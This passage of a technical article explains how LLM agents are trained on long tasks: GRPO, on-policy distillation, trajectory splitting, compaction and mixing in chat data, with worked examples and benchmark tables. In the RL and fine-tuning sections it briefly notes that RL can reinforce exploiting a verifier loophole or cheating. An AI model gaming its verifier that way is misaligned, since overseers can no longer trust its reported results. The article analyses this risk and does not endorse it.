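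Counting trajectories exaggerates the difference, because some are much longer than others. Trajectories in the OpenThoughts-Agent length check averaged about 14,700 tokens, so a set of 100,000 would contain roughly 1.5 billion. TerminalHorizon's training allowed at most 262,144 tokens per trajectory, so its 2,852 trajectories supplied at most 750 million tokens, and probably far fewer. TerminalHorizon's dataset is therefore also smaller in tokens, by at least a factor of about two.

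The table still can't show that having fewer trajectories is an advantage, because the sets came from different teachers and kinds of tasks, and the scores came from different teams. A newer and better teacher could easily help more than another 50,000 attempts by an older one. Most of these sets were also designed for terminal work, whereas two of OpenThoughts-Agent's four sources consist of software repairs, which help less on Terminal-Bench than on SWE-bench.

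A strong starting model might also need fewer examples because it has already learned the individual skills, perhaps from agent data in its earlier training. The evidence on this is mixed. In 2024 experiments, Song, Xiong and colleagues found that weak models gained more from agent trajectories than stronger ones, and that performance on unfamiliar tasks began to level off between 1,000 and 50,000 trajectories. But those trajectories averaged only 3.9 turns, and a capable model may have had little left to learn from them. Training on TerminalHorizon's data raised the Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores of three Qwen3.5 models, the largest with 122 billion parameters, by 13 to 15 points each. None of the three was weak initially, so the experiment does not show how much the same data would help a model like Qwen3-8B.

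Zou and colleagues' model was still improving when the training set reached 2,852 trajectories, up from 1,000, so 3,000 may not be enough. In the OpenThoughts-Agent study, however, tripling the number of attempts at the same tasks brought almost no improvement. In both studies, the additional data that helped contained new tasks or new versions of old ones.

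## What does each stage of training contribute?

Most of the datasets compared above were for SFT, but a developer can use the same repair task at several stages of training, in a different form at each.

| Stage | What the model trains on | Source of the training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Finished trajectories, mixed with code, documents and other text | The next token, usually including the observations |
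| SFT | A teacher's trajectories | The teacher's tokens, with observations masked |
| RL | The model's own rollouts | A score for each finished rollout |
| On-policy distillation | The model's own rollouts | A teacher's probabilities at every token |

In mid-training and SFT, the model learns from finished records that a developer can store and reuse. In RL and on-policy distillation, the model generates its own attempts at the task, so the developer needs a running environment, and these attempts, called rollouts, go out of date as the model changes.

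### Mid-training

Mid-training uses far more text than SFT and treats a trajectory like any other document. Because the loss usually covers the observations, the model learns what a failing test looks like as well as how to respond to it. This knowledge may not help until later in training. When Zhang and colleagues left observations unmasked in SFT, their small models showed no benefit until after RL.

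The Russian technology company Yandex reports a similar delayed benefit in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). The company trained an open model on 17.5 trillion tokens of general text, extended its context window in two stages, and added a final stage for reasoning and agent interaction. Agent trajectories introduced during pre-training improved the model's scores on agent benchmarks after SFT. SFT is also meant to teach agent behaviour, so this gain suggests that the earlier trajectories taught the model something that SFT alone did not.

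Yandex also found that loss on held-out text is a limited guide to how well a model will do on later tasks. To compare two mid-training mixtures, a developer may therefore have to take both through SFT, and perhaps RL. That is expensive at this scale, which may partly explain the lack of detailed public comparisons.

### Learning from a group of attempts

A common RL method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for maths problems. The model attempts each task several times, and each rollout gets an advantage that depends on how the other attempts turned out:

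Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are of the rewards in the whole group. A positive advantage makes the tokens in that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the Django login bug, and two pass the hidden tests. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failed one gets −0.58. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, so training reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rarer.

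If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so developers add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) One attempt may have found the right function and put the check one line too high, while another never opened the right file, but both get the same reward and the model learns nothing from either. The model also learns nothing when all eight succeed, because their rewards are again equal.

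Groups in which every attempt fails become much more common as tasks get longer. If each turn succeeds 95% of the time and the agent can't repair its mistakes, it completes a 25-turn task 28% of the time, and about 7% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. On a 100-turn task, the success rate is 0.6%, and about 95% of groups are useless because they contain no success. Doubling the group to 16 attempts only reduces that to 91%.

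These attempts take a lot of compute and time. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia trained an agent model on terminal, software and search tasks with GRPO. Each batch had 64 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or 1,024 rollouts, and a rollout could take up to two hours. Before training, Nvidia measured how difficult the tasks were for the starting model, which allows a developer to leave out tasks that the model always or never solves.

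### One reward for a hundred turns

Even a group with some successes gives an imprecise signal, because every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. In the 25-turn repair described earlier, the agent put the check in the wrong place at turn 13 and moved it at turn 17. Because the run passed, GRPO would make both edits more likely. Training would also discourage every turn of a failed 100-turn run, even if 95 of them were sensible.

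With enough rollouts these errors average out, since good decisions appear more often in successful runs. But this can take many rollouts. Suppose a choice at turn 40 raises the chance of success from 20% to 30%. Because the result also depends on the other 99 turns, it would take about 150 rollouts with each option before the difference reached two standard errors. If the verifier has a loophole, the same process will reinforce behavior that exploits it.

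In *T1* (2026), a study of RL for long terminal tasks, only the last token of a trajectory can have a nonzero reward. RL has to adjust the probabilities of the exact tokens that the model produced, but a harness usually stores text, and converting the text back can produce different tokens. *T1* therefore records the token IDs in each turn and joins them to form the training sequence.

### Does RL need SFT first?

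In the OpenThoughts-Agent project, Raoof and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B. They used a relative of GRPO called RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the other attempts and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. As with GRPO, a group of identical rewards provides no training signal. They started RL directly on one model and gave another light SFT first, using about 10,000 software-repair trajectories from GLM-4.7.

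| Training | SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks (%) | OpenThoughts-TBLite (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| RL only | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Light SFT only | 23.7 | 14.8 | 6.7 | 15.1 |
| Light SFT, then RL | 35.7 | 16.0 | 13.5 | 21.7 |

Without SFT, RL had few successful attempts to learn from. It improved the score on the easier terminal tasks but made the model worse at repairing software. After SFT, the same model passed often enough to make comparing its attempts useful, and RL then raised the average score by more than six points.

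Raoof and colleagues conclude that "undertrained" SFT models benefit more from RL. But their comparison includes no RL run that starts from a more heavily trained model, so it shows only that some SFT is better than none.

They also compared the two-stage model with an 8B model trained by SFT alone on 100,000 trajectories. Over seven benchmarks, the two-stage model averaged 27.9% and the SFT-only model 27.4%, which is effectively a tie. The two-stage model was better on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (13.5% against 10.9%) and worse on the full SWE-bench Verified (31.9% against 38.9%). Overall, RL on about 5,000 tasks therefore helped roughly as much as 90,000 more teacher trajectories. RL used less data but not necessarily less compute, since each RL task needs several fresh attempts. The main RL run took about 46 hours on 24 A100 GPUs.

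### The best RL tasks were short

The project then repeated the RL run with eight task sources, keeping everything else the same. The 21.7% result came from pymethods2test, a collection of programming-contest problems rewritten so that each requires a single Python function. The reference solutions average about 20 lines. The agent doesn't have to navigate a project, edit several files or keep track of what it did earlier in the terminal.

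The second-best source, the software repairs in R2E-Gym, averaged 17.4%, and a set of coding problems from Nemotron averaged 16.2%. The other five averaged between 14.1% and 15.6%, about the same as the model before RL. Since repeating a run can change the average by about two points, pymethods2test is the only source that clearly helped.

RL on short functions raised the score on real software repairs by 12 points, which is some evidence against the view that long tasks need long training data. Raoof and colleagues attribute the gain to a change in how the model worked. Before RL, it tended to get stuck in loops of thinking and searching through files. Afterwards, it explored briefly, made an edit and submitted it. A model can learn a habit like that on a short task and use it on a long one.

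However, the model had already seen thousands of multi-turn repairs in SFT. The experiment therefore shows that the tasks used for RL can be much shorter than the ones the model will eventually face if it has already seen longer work, but not that short tasks are enough by themselves. Kim and colleagues similarly found that RL on shortened puzzles carried over to longer ones.

Short tasks aren't always useful for RL either. The code-contests source also consists of competitive programming, but the model trained on it averaged 15.1% on the benchmarks. Its average training reward rose only from 0.06 to 0.14, so most attempts still failed at the end. The tasks in inferredbugs, which come from bugs in real projects, were easier to learn from, and their average reward rose from 0.21 to 0.46. Yet the model trained on them did little better on the benchmarks, averaging 15.6%. Good RL tasks apparently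 have to be solvable some of the time and also teach something useful elsewhere, and the training reward only shows whether the model can solve them.

The planted bugs from SWE-smith were the best source for SFT but brought no gain in RL. The starting model had already trained on SWE-smith trajectories, so it may have had little left to learn from these bugs. The eight sources might rank differently for a model with different SFT.

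### Judging every token

On-policy distillation deals with the weak signal by replacing the final reward with a teacher's judgement of each token. The student attempts the task, and the teacher then reads the student's rollout and computes which token it would have expected at each point. Men and colleagues write the loss as a sum over turns k and the tokens j within each turn:

L = Σₖ Σⱼ KL(pₖⱼ ‖ qₖⱼ)

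where p is the student's probability distribution over possible next tokens, q is the teacher's, and the loss is averaged over the student's rollouts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v))

where v runs over the possible tokens.

Take turn 13 of the Django repair, and suppose that a single token decides where the check goes. The student gives a probability of 80% to the top of the function and 20% to the correct place further down. The teacher gives 10% and 90%. The divergence is

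0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36

At a routine token, such as a closing bracket, the two models assign similar probabilities and the divergence is close to zero, so the loss is concentrated on the decision in turn 13 that needs to change. On-policy distillation provides a number for each of the 6,000 tokens the model wrote, whereas GRPO provides one for the entire repair. Distillation also works when every attempt fails, because the teacher can still assign higher probability to some tokens than to others.

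Like DAgger, the method trains the student in situations that its own mistakes lead to. But the student always chooses its own actions, and the teacher supplies probabilities rather than the whole actions used in DAgger.

Comparing full distributions takes a lot of memory, so many developers look only at the token the student chose and use ln(q/p) as its reward. In the example, the reward is −2.08 if the student chooses the top of the function and +1.50 if it chooses the correct place. These average to −1.36, the divergence with its sign reversed, but a single sample can be far from that. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using the full vocabulary because it gives more stable estimates of how to change the weights. Men and colleagues compromised by comparing the 100 tokens to which the student assigned the highest probabilities.

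### Where distillation beats GRPO

Men and colleagues compared the two methods in their crafting world. They started with three of the models described earlier, whose early training data contained only good reasoning styles, equal parts good and poor, or twice as much poor as good. They trained each model further on short, middle-length or long alchemy tasks, then tested it on all three lengths in alchemy, farming and electronics. The table shows the average success rate in single attempts. Each cell gives the results of training on short, middle-length and long tasks, in that order.

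| Early training data | Before (%) | After GRPO (%) | After distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All good | 79.3 | 79.4 / 79.0 / 79.2 | 77.6 / 77.9 / 78.2 |
| Half poor | 26.1 | 36.2 / 39.6 / 38.5 | 42.7 / 41.4 / 41.3 |
| Two-thirds poor | 15.2 | 22.6 / 14.9 / 13.6 | 33.6 / 34.1 / 33.8 |

When all the early data was good, neither method helped. The models still failed about a fifth of the tasks, apparently because they didn't know the recipes well enough, which neither method could fix.

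Distillation had its largest advantage with the worst data. The model trained on that data solved almost no middle-length or long tasks, so nearly all its GRPO groups must have consisted entirely of failures. In some of these runs, Men and colleagues found that GRPO did not at first move the weights in any consistent direction. GRPO still raised the average from 15.2% to 22.6% because the model sometimes solved short tasks. The 8B model that went into RL without SFT may have had the same problem. In both cases, earlier training determined whether RL had any successes to learn from.

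After training on half-poor data from middle-length tasks, the distilled model did slightly better in single attempts. But the GRPO model solved 55.3% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 46.7% for the distilled model and 44.0% for the original. Distillation made the model more reliable but gave it few new ways to succeed. The GRPO model's attempts stayed more varied, which would help if the developer planned more RL.

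The comparison also gives distillation an advantage because the student learned from a teacher that had solved every alchemy task, whereas GRPO had to find solutions by trial and error. A developer working on problems that no available model can solve has no such teacher and may need RL to produce one.

### When the teacher knows another way

A teacher that solves every task can still harm a student's performance. Men and colleagues trained a second teacher that, like the first, solved all its tasks, but it made the same items from different ingredients. In their illustration, one recipe for wool uses water, grass seed and a lamb, while the other uses water, cotton seed and spinning. The table compares the results for the student with half-poor data after it learned from each teacher.

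| Middle-length tasks, single attempts | Alchemy, the subject taught (%) | Farming (%) | Electronics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 13.0 | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Teacher with the student's recipes | 42.2 | 30.9 | 26.5 |
| Teacher with other recipes | 6.1 | 27.0 | 20.8 |

The second teacher taught only alchemy, but training on it made the student worse at alchemy and better at the other two subjects. Early in training, the student learned the teacher's way of planning, which is useful in any subject. Later, the two disagreed mostly about recipes, and a correct step from the student's own recipe counted as an error if the teacher would have chosen a different one. The student lost its old recipes without properly learning the new ones, and its performance in alchemy collapsed.

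This is a limitation of the signal itself. The divergence measures disagreement with the teacher, which is the same as error only if the teacher assigns high probability to every good solution. In software, many different repairs can pass the same tests, so the problem could easily arise outside the toy world.

Men and colleagues conclude that SFT is better for teaching task-specific facts and procedures, while RL and distillation are better for strengthening general ways of planning that the model has already seen. The results with pymethods2test fit this division. The 8B model can't have learned much about the layout of large projects from short functions, but training on them could have changed how it used what it knew.

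### Merging several experts

A model that has to code, search the web and hold a conversation needs RL on very different tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training separate experts for different domains with SFT and RL, then combining them into one model through on-policy distillation, in which a single student attempts tasks from all the domains and learns from the experts. According to the paper, this avoids the loss of performance that often results from averaging the experts' weights or running RL on a mixture of domains.

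Moonshot AI also used distillation for Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026. The abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), confirms that RL covered general, agentic and coding domains at several levels of reasoning effort, but doesn't mention merging. The other details come from outside accounts of the full report. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes nine teachers, one for each combination of three domains and three effort levels, all built in-house and distilled into a single model. A summary by the newsletter ArXivIQ, also titled *Kimi K3*, gives the order as SFT, RL, then distillation.

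For each task, the student learns from the teacher for that domain and effort level. According to the summary, each token's reward is based on the teacher's probabilities and capped in size. Without a cap, one token to which the teacher assigned a near-zero probability could outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

The RL needed a very large number of environments. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports a total of 51.2 million sandboxes, which are small isolated virtual machines, for training and evaluation. Saving a sandbox's state took 133 milliseconds, and restoring it took 49. The abstract also describes persistent rollouts and sandboxes, with contexts of up to a million tokens.

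Building the teachers in-house avoids dependence on other companies, and it may also reduce the risk of the recipe clash in the crafting study. Teachers that start from the same model as the student should use mostly the same procedures. Nvidia's agent and reasoning teachers for Nemotron 3.5 both continue from the same RL checkpoint.

Other developers use similar distillation to undo forgetting. Men and colleagues list GLM-5 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 as examples. These models go through several stages of RL, and skills learned in one stage can fade in the next. Earlier versions of the model then serve as teachers to restore those skills.

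Merging works best when the experts plan in compatible ways. In another crafting experiment, each teacher model succeeded in one subject and scored zero on the other two. After learning from the alchemy teacher alone, a student's success rate on middle-length tasks rose from 42.0% to 61.6% in alchemy and from 34.9% to 52.6% in farming. But when the teachers' ways of planning had nothing in common, learning from a new one made the student forget much of what it had learned from the others.

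Experts trained for different levels of effort might seem to conflict like this, since one writes a short answer where another reasons at length. Kimi K3 presumably avoids the problem because the effort setting indicates which style to use. The model scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but its results can't show how much the merging contributed, because it also has a new architecture, different training data, and more than twice as many parameters as Kimi K2.

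## How is a model trained on tasks longer than its context window?

Most published agent training uses contexts far shorter than Kimi K3's million tokens. Raoof and colleagues used 32,768 tokens, and even the long TerminalHorizon runs had a limit of 262,144. A task of several hundred turns can exceed both limits. Ahmad and colleagues' coding trajectories average roughly 720 tokens per turn. At that rate, a 128,000-token window fills up after about 180 turns, and a 700-turn task produces about 500,000 tokens.

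A harness can keep an agent running past the context limit by deleting or shortening old turns. In training, the model can likewise only learn from a sequence that fits in its window. Cutting off the end of a longer trajectory removes the part where the agent finishes the task, while cutting off the start removes information that later steps depend on. For example, an agent that spends nine hours reproducing a research paper reads the paper at the start but still needs the paper's settings and reported results when it checks its work at the end.

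### Cutting a trajectory into pieces

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, trained an agent to reproduce machine-learning papers. They collected papers from major conferences and had a model write a marking rubric for each one, based on the paper and its official code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then produced thousands of long trajectories, which they filtered for quality. To train GLM-4.5-Air on trajectories that exceeded its window, they split each one as follows:

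1. Put the task text and the turns in which the agent reads the paper at the start of every piece.
2. Fill the rest of the window with a stretch of later turns, leaving out everything in between.
3. Start the next stretch a little before the last one ended, so that neighbouring pieces overlap.

Suppose a trajectory has N = 500,000 tokens and the window holds W = 128,000. The fixed start takes up P = 28,000 tokens, which leaves 100,000 for later history, and the overlap is O = 20,000. (The last two figures are invented.) Each new piece moves forward by 80,000 tokens, so the number of pieces, rounding the fraction up, is

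1 + ⌈(N − W) / (W − P − O)⌉ = 1 + ⌈372,000 / 80,000⌉ = 6

| Piece | Fixed start (tokens) | Later history (tokens) | Left out in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–28,000 | 28,000–128,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 0–28,000 | 108,000–208,000 | 80,000 |
| 3 | 0–28,000 | 188,000–288,000 | 160,000 |
| 4 | 0–28,000 | 268,000–368,000 | 240,000 |
| 5 | 0–28,000 | 348,000–448,000 | 320,000 |
| 6 | 0–28,000 | 428,000–500,000 | 400,000 |

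The six pieces contain 740,000 tokens, 48% more than the original 500,000, but they need less computation for attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence length. The six pieces need only about 37% as many comparisons as the original would as a single sequence.

The overlap helps with actions at the start of a piece, which have almost no recent history. In piece 2, an action just after token 108,000 comes right after the paper, but piece 1 also contains that action, along with everything that led up to it. The loss counts the action in both pieces.

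The drawback is that later pieces omit the middle of the run. An action at token 400,000, in piece 5, follows only the paper and the latest 52,000 tokens of work. If the teacher based that action on a result from token 150,000, the student learns to write down a number whose source isn't in its context, which is close to learning to make it up. Code and notes saved to disk reduce the problem, because the agent can open them again.

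Liu and colleagues tested the model on PaperBench, where a judge model grades reproductions of 20 papers against rubrics from the papers' authors. In the version they used, the judge reads the code without running it. Before training on the split trajectories, the model worked for an average of 115 turns and 1.5 hours, and scored 38.6. After training, it averaged 733 turns and 8.9 hours, and scored 55.9.

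This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. The earlier version had been through SFT on general knowledge, coding, maths and search, so the 17-point gain also reflects thousands of new examples of this task. The paper doesn't test a model trained on the same trajectories cut off after the first window, which would have shown how much the later pieces contributed.

Liu and colleagues then trained the model with RL. A full attempt can take 12 hours, so they stopped attempts after 2 hours in the first stage, 4 in the second and 6 in the third. The judge scored whatever code existed by then. Because the rubrics give partial credit, unfinished attempts can earn different scores, so the model can learn even from a group in which no attempt succeeds. The team split the rollouts the same way as the SFT data.

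The PaperBench score rose to 57.3, 58.7 and 62.6 after the three stages. The first two gains are small enough to be chance, since the score on one paper fell from 42.6 to 1.3 after the first stage and returned to 35.8 after the second. The final model scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking (51.3), which is nearly ten times as large, but lower than its own teacher (69.8). RL helped less on other work. The model solved 10 more of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 1 more of 48 hard terminal tasks and 8 more of 300 security tasks.

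### Turning trajectories into reading questions

Splitting fits a long task into a short window, but it gives the model no practice at using evidence from much earlier in the task. *ACC* (Su, Fang et al., 2026) argues that ordinary agent SFT gives little such practice even when the whole trajectory fits, because most of the loss falls on the next tool call, which usually depends on the latest result. Only the final answer depends on evidence from the whole search.

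Agent Context Compilation turns the trajectory into a reading comprehension question. In one example, an agent has to identify a song that a French metal band covered and that also appears on two live albums by the original group. The agent finds the answer, "Les Tzars", by searching three times and opening one page after each search. The compiled example puts these three pages into one long context in random order, along with distractors, which are pages that the searches returned but the agent never opened. One distractor is about treating eating disorders, because the metal band is called Anorexia Nervosa. The student has to answer the original question from this context, without tools.

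For software repairs, the context contains the faulty files and some irrelevant ones, and the answer is the patch. For database questions, the context contains the full tables. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the reasoning for each answer. It solved only about 10% of the software questions, so the team showed it the correct patch and asked for reasoning that led to it. The model being trained may therefore learn from reasoning that would not have led to the fault without the patch.

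Su and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on 10,802 compiled trajectories of up to 128,000 tokens. The model's score rose from 50.2 to 68.3 on MRCR, which tests whether a model can tell similar requests apart in a long conversation, and from 69.9 to 77.5 on GraphWalks, which requires following links through a large network written out as text. Ordinary SFT on the search trajectories lowered the scores to 42.2 on MRCR and 57.9 on GraphWalks. The compiled data added at most 1.5 points on four long-document tests of a more conventional kind. The main experiments did not test the model as an agent.

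Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajLong*, did test agents, and used their questions mainly in mid-training. They wrote three kinds:

- Retrieval questions ask for one exact passage among several on the same subject.
- Multi-document questions require combining evidence from different turns.
- State-tracking questions ask what a file contained at a certain point, or which edit last changed a line.

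A state-tracking question about the Django repair might require the model to write out the login function as it stood after the second edit, when the agent had moved the check. The context would end before the agent next opened the file, so the model would have to apply the edits in order instead of copying the answer.

The team trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 30 billion tokens of general text and 10 billion tokens made from trajectories, with a 256,000-token context, and then gave every version the same SFT. CorpusQA in the table tests reasoning over long documents.

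| Mid-training data | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWE-Bench Pro (%) | CorpusQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mid-training | 42.1 | 24.2 | 55.9 |
| General text and trajectories, observations masked | 53.2 | 33.9 | 61.0 |
| General text and trajectories, nothing masked | 53.6 | 35.9 | 61.8 |
| General text and compiled questions | 54.4 | 36.4 | 63.8 |

Mid-training that included unaltered trajectories added 11.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, and turning them into questions added another 0.8. Some of the 11.5 points may come from the general text, which the first model was not trained on. Each kind of question, used alone, led to a lower SWE-bench Verified score than the unaltered trajectories did. Leaving observations unmasked gave higher scores on six of the seven benchmarks in this comparison, mostly by small margins. This adds to the evidence that observations can be useful training material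 before RL.

The questions helped more when Peng and colleagues skipped mid-training and mixed them into SFT. Their data raised the SWE-Bench Pro score from 24.2% to 31.1%, while ACC's data raised it to 27.2%. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions, their data raised the score from 12.5% to 13.6%, while ACC's lowered it to 10.2%. A model that reads long texts better can therefore be a worse search agent.

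### Training a model to summarise its own history

When the context window fills up, many harnesses have a model summarise the work so far, and the agent continues from that summary, a process developers call compaction. The agent can't use what the summary omits, so the summary's quality matters. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent solved 49.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with the worst summariser and 55.5% with the best.

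They therefore trained the agent to write its own summaries as part of RL. In their main experiment, the agent has a window of 80,000 tokens. When about 10,000 remain, the harness prompts the agent to summarize the goal, completed actions, unresolved errors and likely next steps. The harness then starts a new context with the system instructions, the summary and the last two turns in full. An attempt can include up to three summaries, so it can use up to four windows, or 320,000 tokens.

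The only reward depends on whether the finished task passes, and it applies to the summaries as well as the actions. If a summary leaves out a file path the agent needs later and the task fails, training makes that summary less likely. Summaries get no separate score because it is hard to know in advance which details the agent will need.

Compaction makes the length of attempts vary more, and GRPO would have to wait for the slowest attempt in each group. Li, Hou and colleagues instead run one attempt per task and train a second model, the critic, to predict the final reward from any point. The advantage then depends on how the outcome compares with the critic's prediction. If they treated each context window as a separate attempt, a summary written early in the task would appear to come just before the final tests. To correct for this, they multiply the summary's advantage by (γλ)^N, where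 γλ is slightly below 1 and N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later windows.

The table shows results for GLM-4.5-Air on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and all of Terminal-Bench 2.0. All four versions could use compaction during the tests.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| RL without compaction | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| RL with compaction, summaries left out of the loss | 64.5 | 21.7 |
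| RL with compaction, summaries included | 66.4 | 26.2 |

Including the summaries in the loss added 1.9 and 4.5 points. These differences are not much larger than the variation between test runs, but GLM-4.7-Flash also improved on both benchmarks, by 1.5 and 7.8 points. The summaries grew longer and more detailed during training when they counted towards the loss, and shorter when they did not. Z.ai has since used the method to train its larger model GLM-5.2.

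Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, trains its Composer model in a similar way. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush report that Composer's summaries average about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 5,000 for a carefully prompted alternative, and halve the loss of accuracy from compaction. The figures come from Cursor's own benchmark. In one 170-turn run, an early version of Composer adapted the game Doom to run on a simulated processor. In its summary, the model listed the files it had changed and the fixes that had worked, noted that the program still crashed, and suggested finding out what had triggered the crash.

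### Splitting the work among parallel copies

An alternative to summarizing a long history is to divide the task among several agents so that none of them accumulates the whole history. In *Kimi K2.5*, the Kimi Team (2026) trained a main agent, the orchestrator, to create helper agents and assign them parts of a task. The helpers run in parallel, each with its own context, and send back only their results. If 20 helpers each read 50,000 tokens and return 1,000, they read a million tokens in total but add only 20,000 to the orchestrator's context.

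RL updates only the orchestrator. The helpers are fixed earlier versions of the model, and training treats their reports like any other observation. This avoids having to decide which helper deserves credit, since a correct final answer doesn't mean that every helper did well. The reward is

r = λ₁ r(parallel) + λ₂ r(finish) + r(task)

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating helpers, because it otherwise tends to end up doing everything itself. The second rewards helpers for finishing their assignments, which discourages the orchestrator from creating dozens of useless ones. The weights on both terms fall to zero during training, leaving only the reward for success at the task.

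The Kimi Team also limits the number of critical steps in an attempt, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest helper in each group. If the orchestrator takes one step and then starts three helpers that need 10, 12 and 40 steps, the total is 41. Splitting the longest job equally between two helpers would reduce the total to 21, but adding another 10-step helper would not reduce it.

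On BrowseComp, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% with helpers. It scored 74.9% as a single agent when the accumulated history was discarded each time the context overflowed, so most of the 17.8-point gain was available without helpers. The clearer advantage of helpers is speed. On WideSearch, a benchmark that involves collecting many separate facts, they reached the same quality 3 to 4.5 times faster. Those searches are easy to divide, unlike a repair in which each test result determines the next edit, and the Kimi Team chose training tasks that favour parallel work.

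### Do million-token windows make these methods unnecessary?

A million-token window could hold the whole 500,000-token trajectory in the earlier example, and there is good evidence that shortening a history can do harm. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of compressing an agent's history with keeping all of it, without training the agent for any of them. On Terminal-Bench 1.0, 11 of the 12 lowered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's success rate, by 5 to 13 points. On SWE-bench Verified, summarising lowered it by 11 points, although deleting old tool results did almost no harm. Training the summariser reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. *SumOne* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cut estimated running costs by about three-quarters, but accuracy fell by four percentage points.

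However, a model may not make good use of everything in its window. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes how performance declines sharply as contexts grow, partly because old errors stay in the context. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that replacing the history with summaries helped a 7-billion-parameter model even in episodes of 48 interactions. But models also struggle to summarise long contexts. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), models that summarise 96,000 tokens at once produce short and inconsistent summaries.

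Li, Hou and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with a 160,000-token window and no compaction, which provides the most direct comparison. This model solved 64.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and 22.1% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 66.4% and 26.2% for the model trained to summarise within 80,000 tokens. The summarising model could use up to 320,000 tokens in total, so the token budgets weren't equal. With a single 160,000-token window instead, its SWE-bench Verified score fell to 61.8%, which suggests that it had come to depend on compaction.

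Keeping contexts short also reduces computation. An agent rereads its context at every turn, so a 700-turn run whose context grows steadily to 500,000 tokens involves reading about 175 million tokens. If summaries keep the average context at 40,000 tokens, the total is 28 million. Caching reduces the computation needed for rereading, though, and using fewer tokens doesn't always make an agent faster. In the study by Satish and colleagues, some agents with compressed histories used a third of the tokens on Terminal-Bench but took 20–80% longer.

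None of these experiments trained with a million-token window, so any claim about how well the methods would work at that length is an extrapolation. Longer windows could reduce the need for trajectory splitting the most, because a large enough window would fit the middle of the trajectory that splitting leaves out. Questions like those in *ACC* and *TrajLong* could become more useful, because a longer window holds more evidence that the model could overlook.

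## What can agent training damage, and which data prevents it?

Ordinary SFT on search trajectories made Su and colleagues' model worse at telling similar requests apart in a long conversation, a skill the search tasks didn't require. Fine-tuning changes weights that many abilities share, and the loss doesn't penalize damage to abilities the new examples don't use. A model can lose general skills such as maths and conversation this way, as well as its tendency to refuse harmful requests. RL adds the risk of reinforcing cheating, because a model that fools its verifier still gets the reward.

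### Mixing in chat data

In 2023 Zeng and colleagues tried to protect general skills by mixing chat data into their agent data. GPT-4 produced most of their 1,866 agent trajectories, and GPT-3.5 did some of the web browsing to save money. They kept only trajectories that earned the full reward, except in web browsing, where they accepted two-thirds of it. The chat data came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had posted online, and included 57,096 conversations with GPT-3.5 and 3,670 with GPT-4. The GPT-4 conversations were better, and the team drew one of them for every four from GPT-3.5.

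They fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, at three sizes. With the sign arranged so that training minimises it, the loss is

L = −η E_agent[log p(y | x)] − (1 − η) E_chat[log p(y | x)]

where y is a response, x is everything before it, and each E is an average over one of the two datasets. The agent share η runs from 0 (chat data only) to 1 (trajectories only). The team tried values in steps of 0.1 on the 7-billion-parameter model and settled on 0.2. Trajectories made up only 3% of the examples, so this setting gave each one about eight times the weight of an average conversation.

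The table shows results on six kinds of agent task that appeared in training, six that did not, and four general tests of knowledge, maths, coding and conversation. The team scaled the scores so that the average over all the models they compared is 1.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Familiar agent tasks | Unseen agent tasks | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 7B | Chat only | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
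| 7B | Trajectories only | 1.34 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 7B | Mixture | 1.96 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 13B | None | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 13B | Chat only | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 13B | Trajectories only | 1.57 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 13B | Mixture | 2.11 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 70B | None | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 70B | Chat only | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
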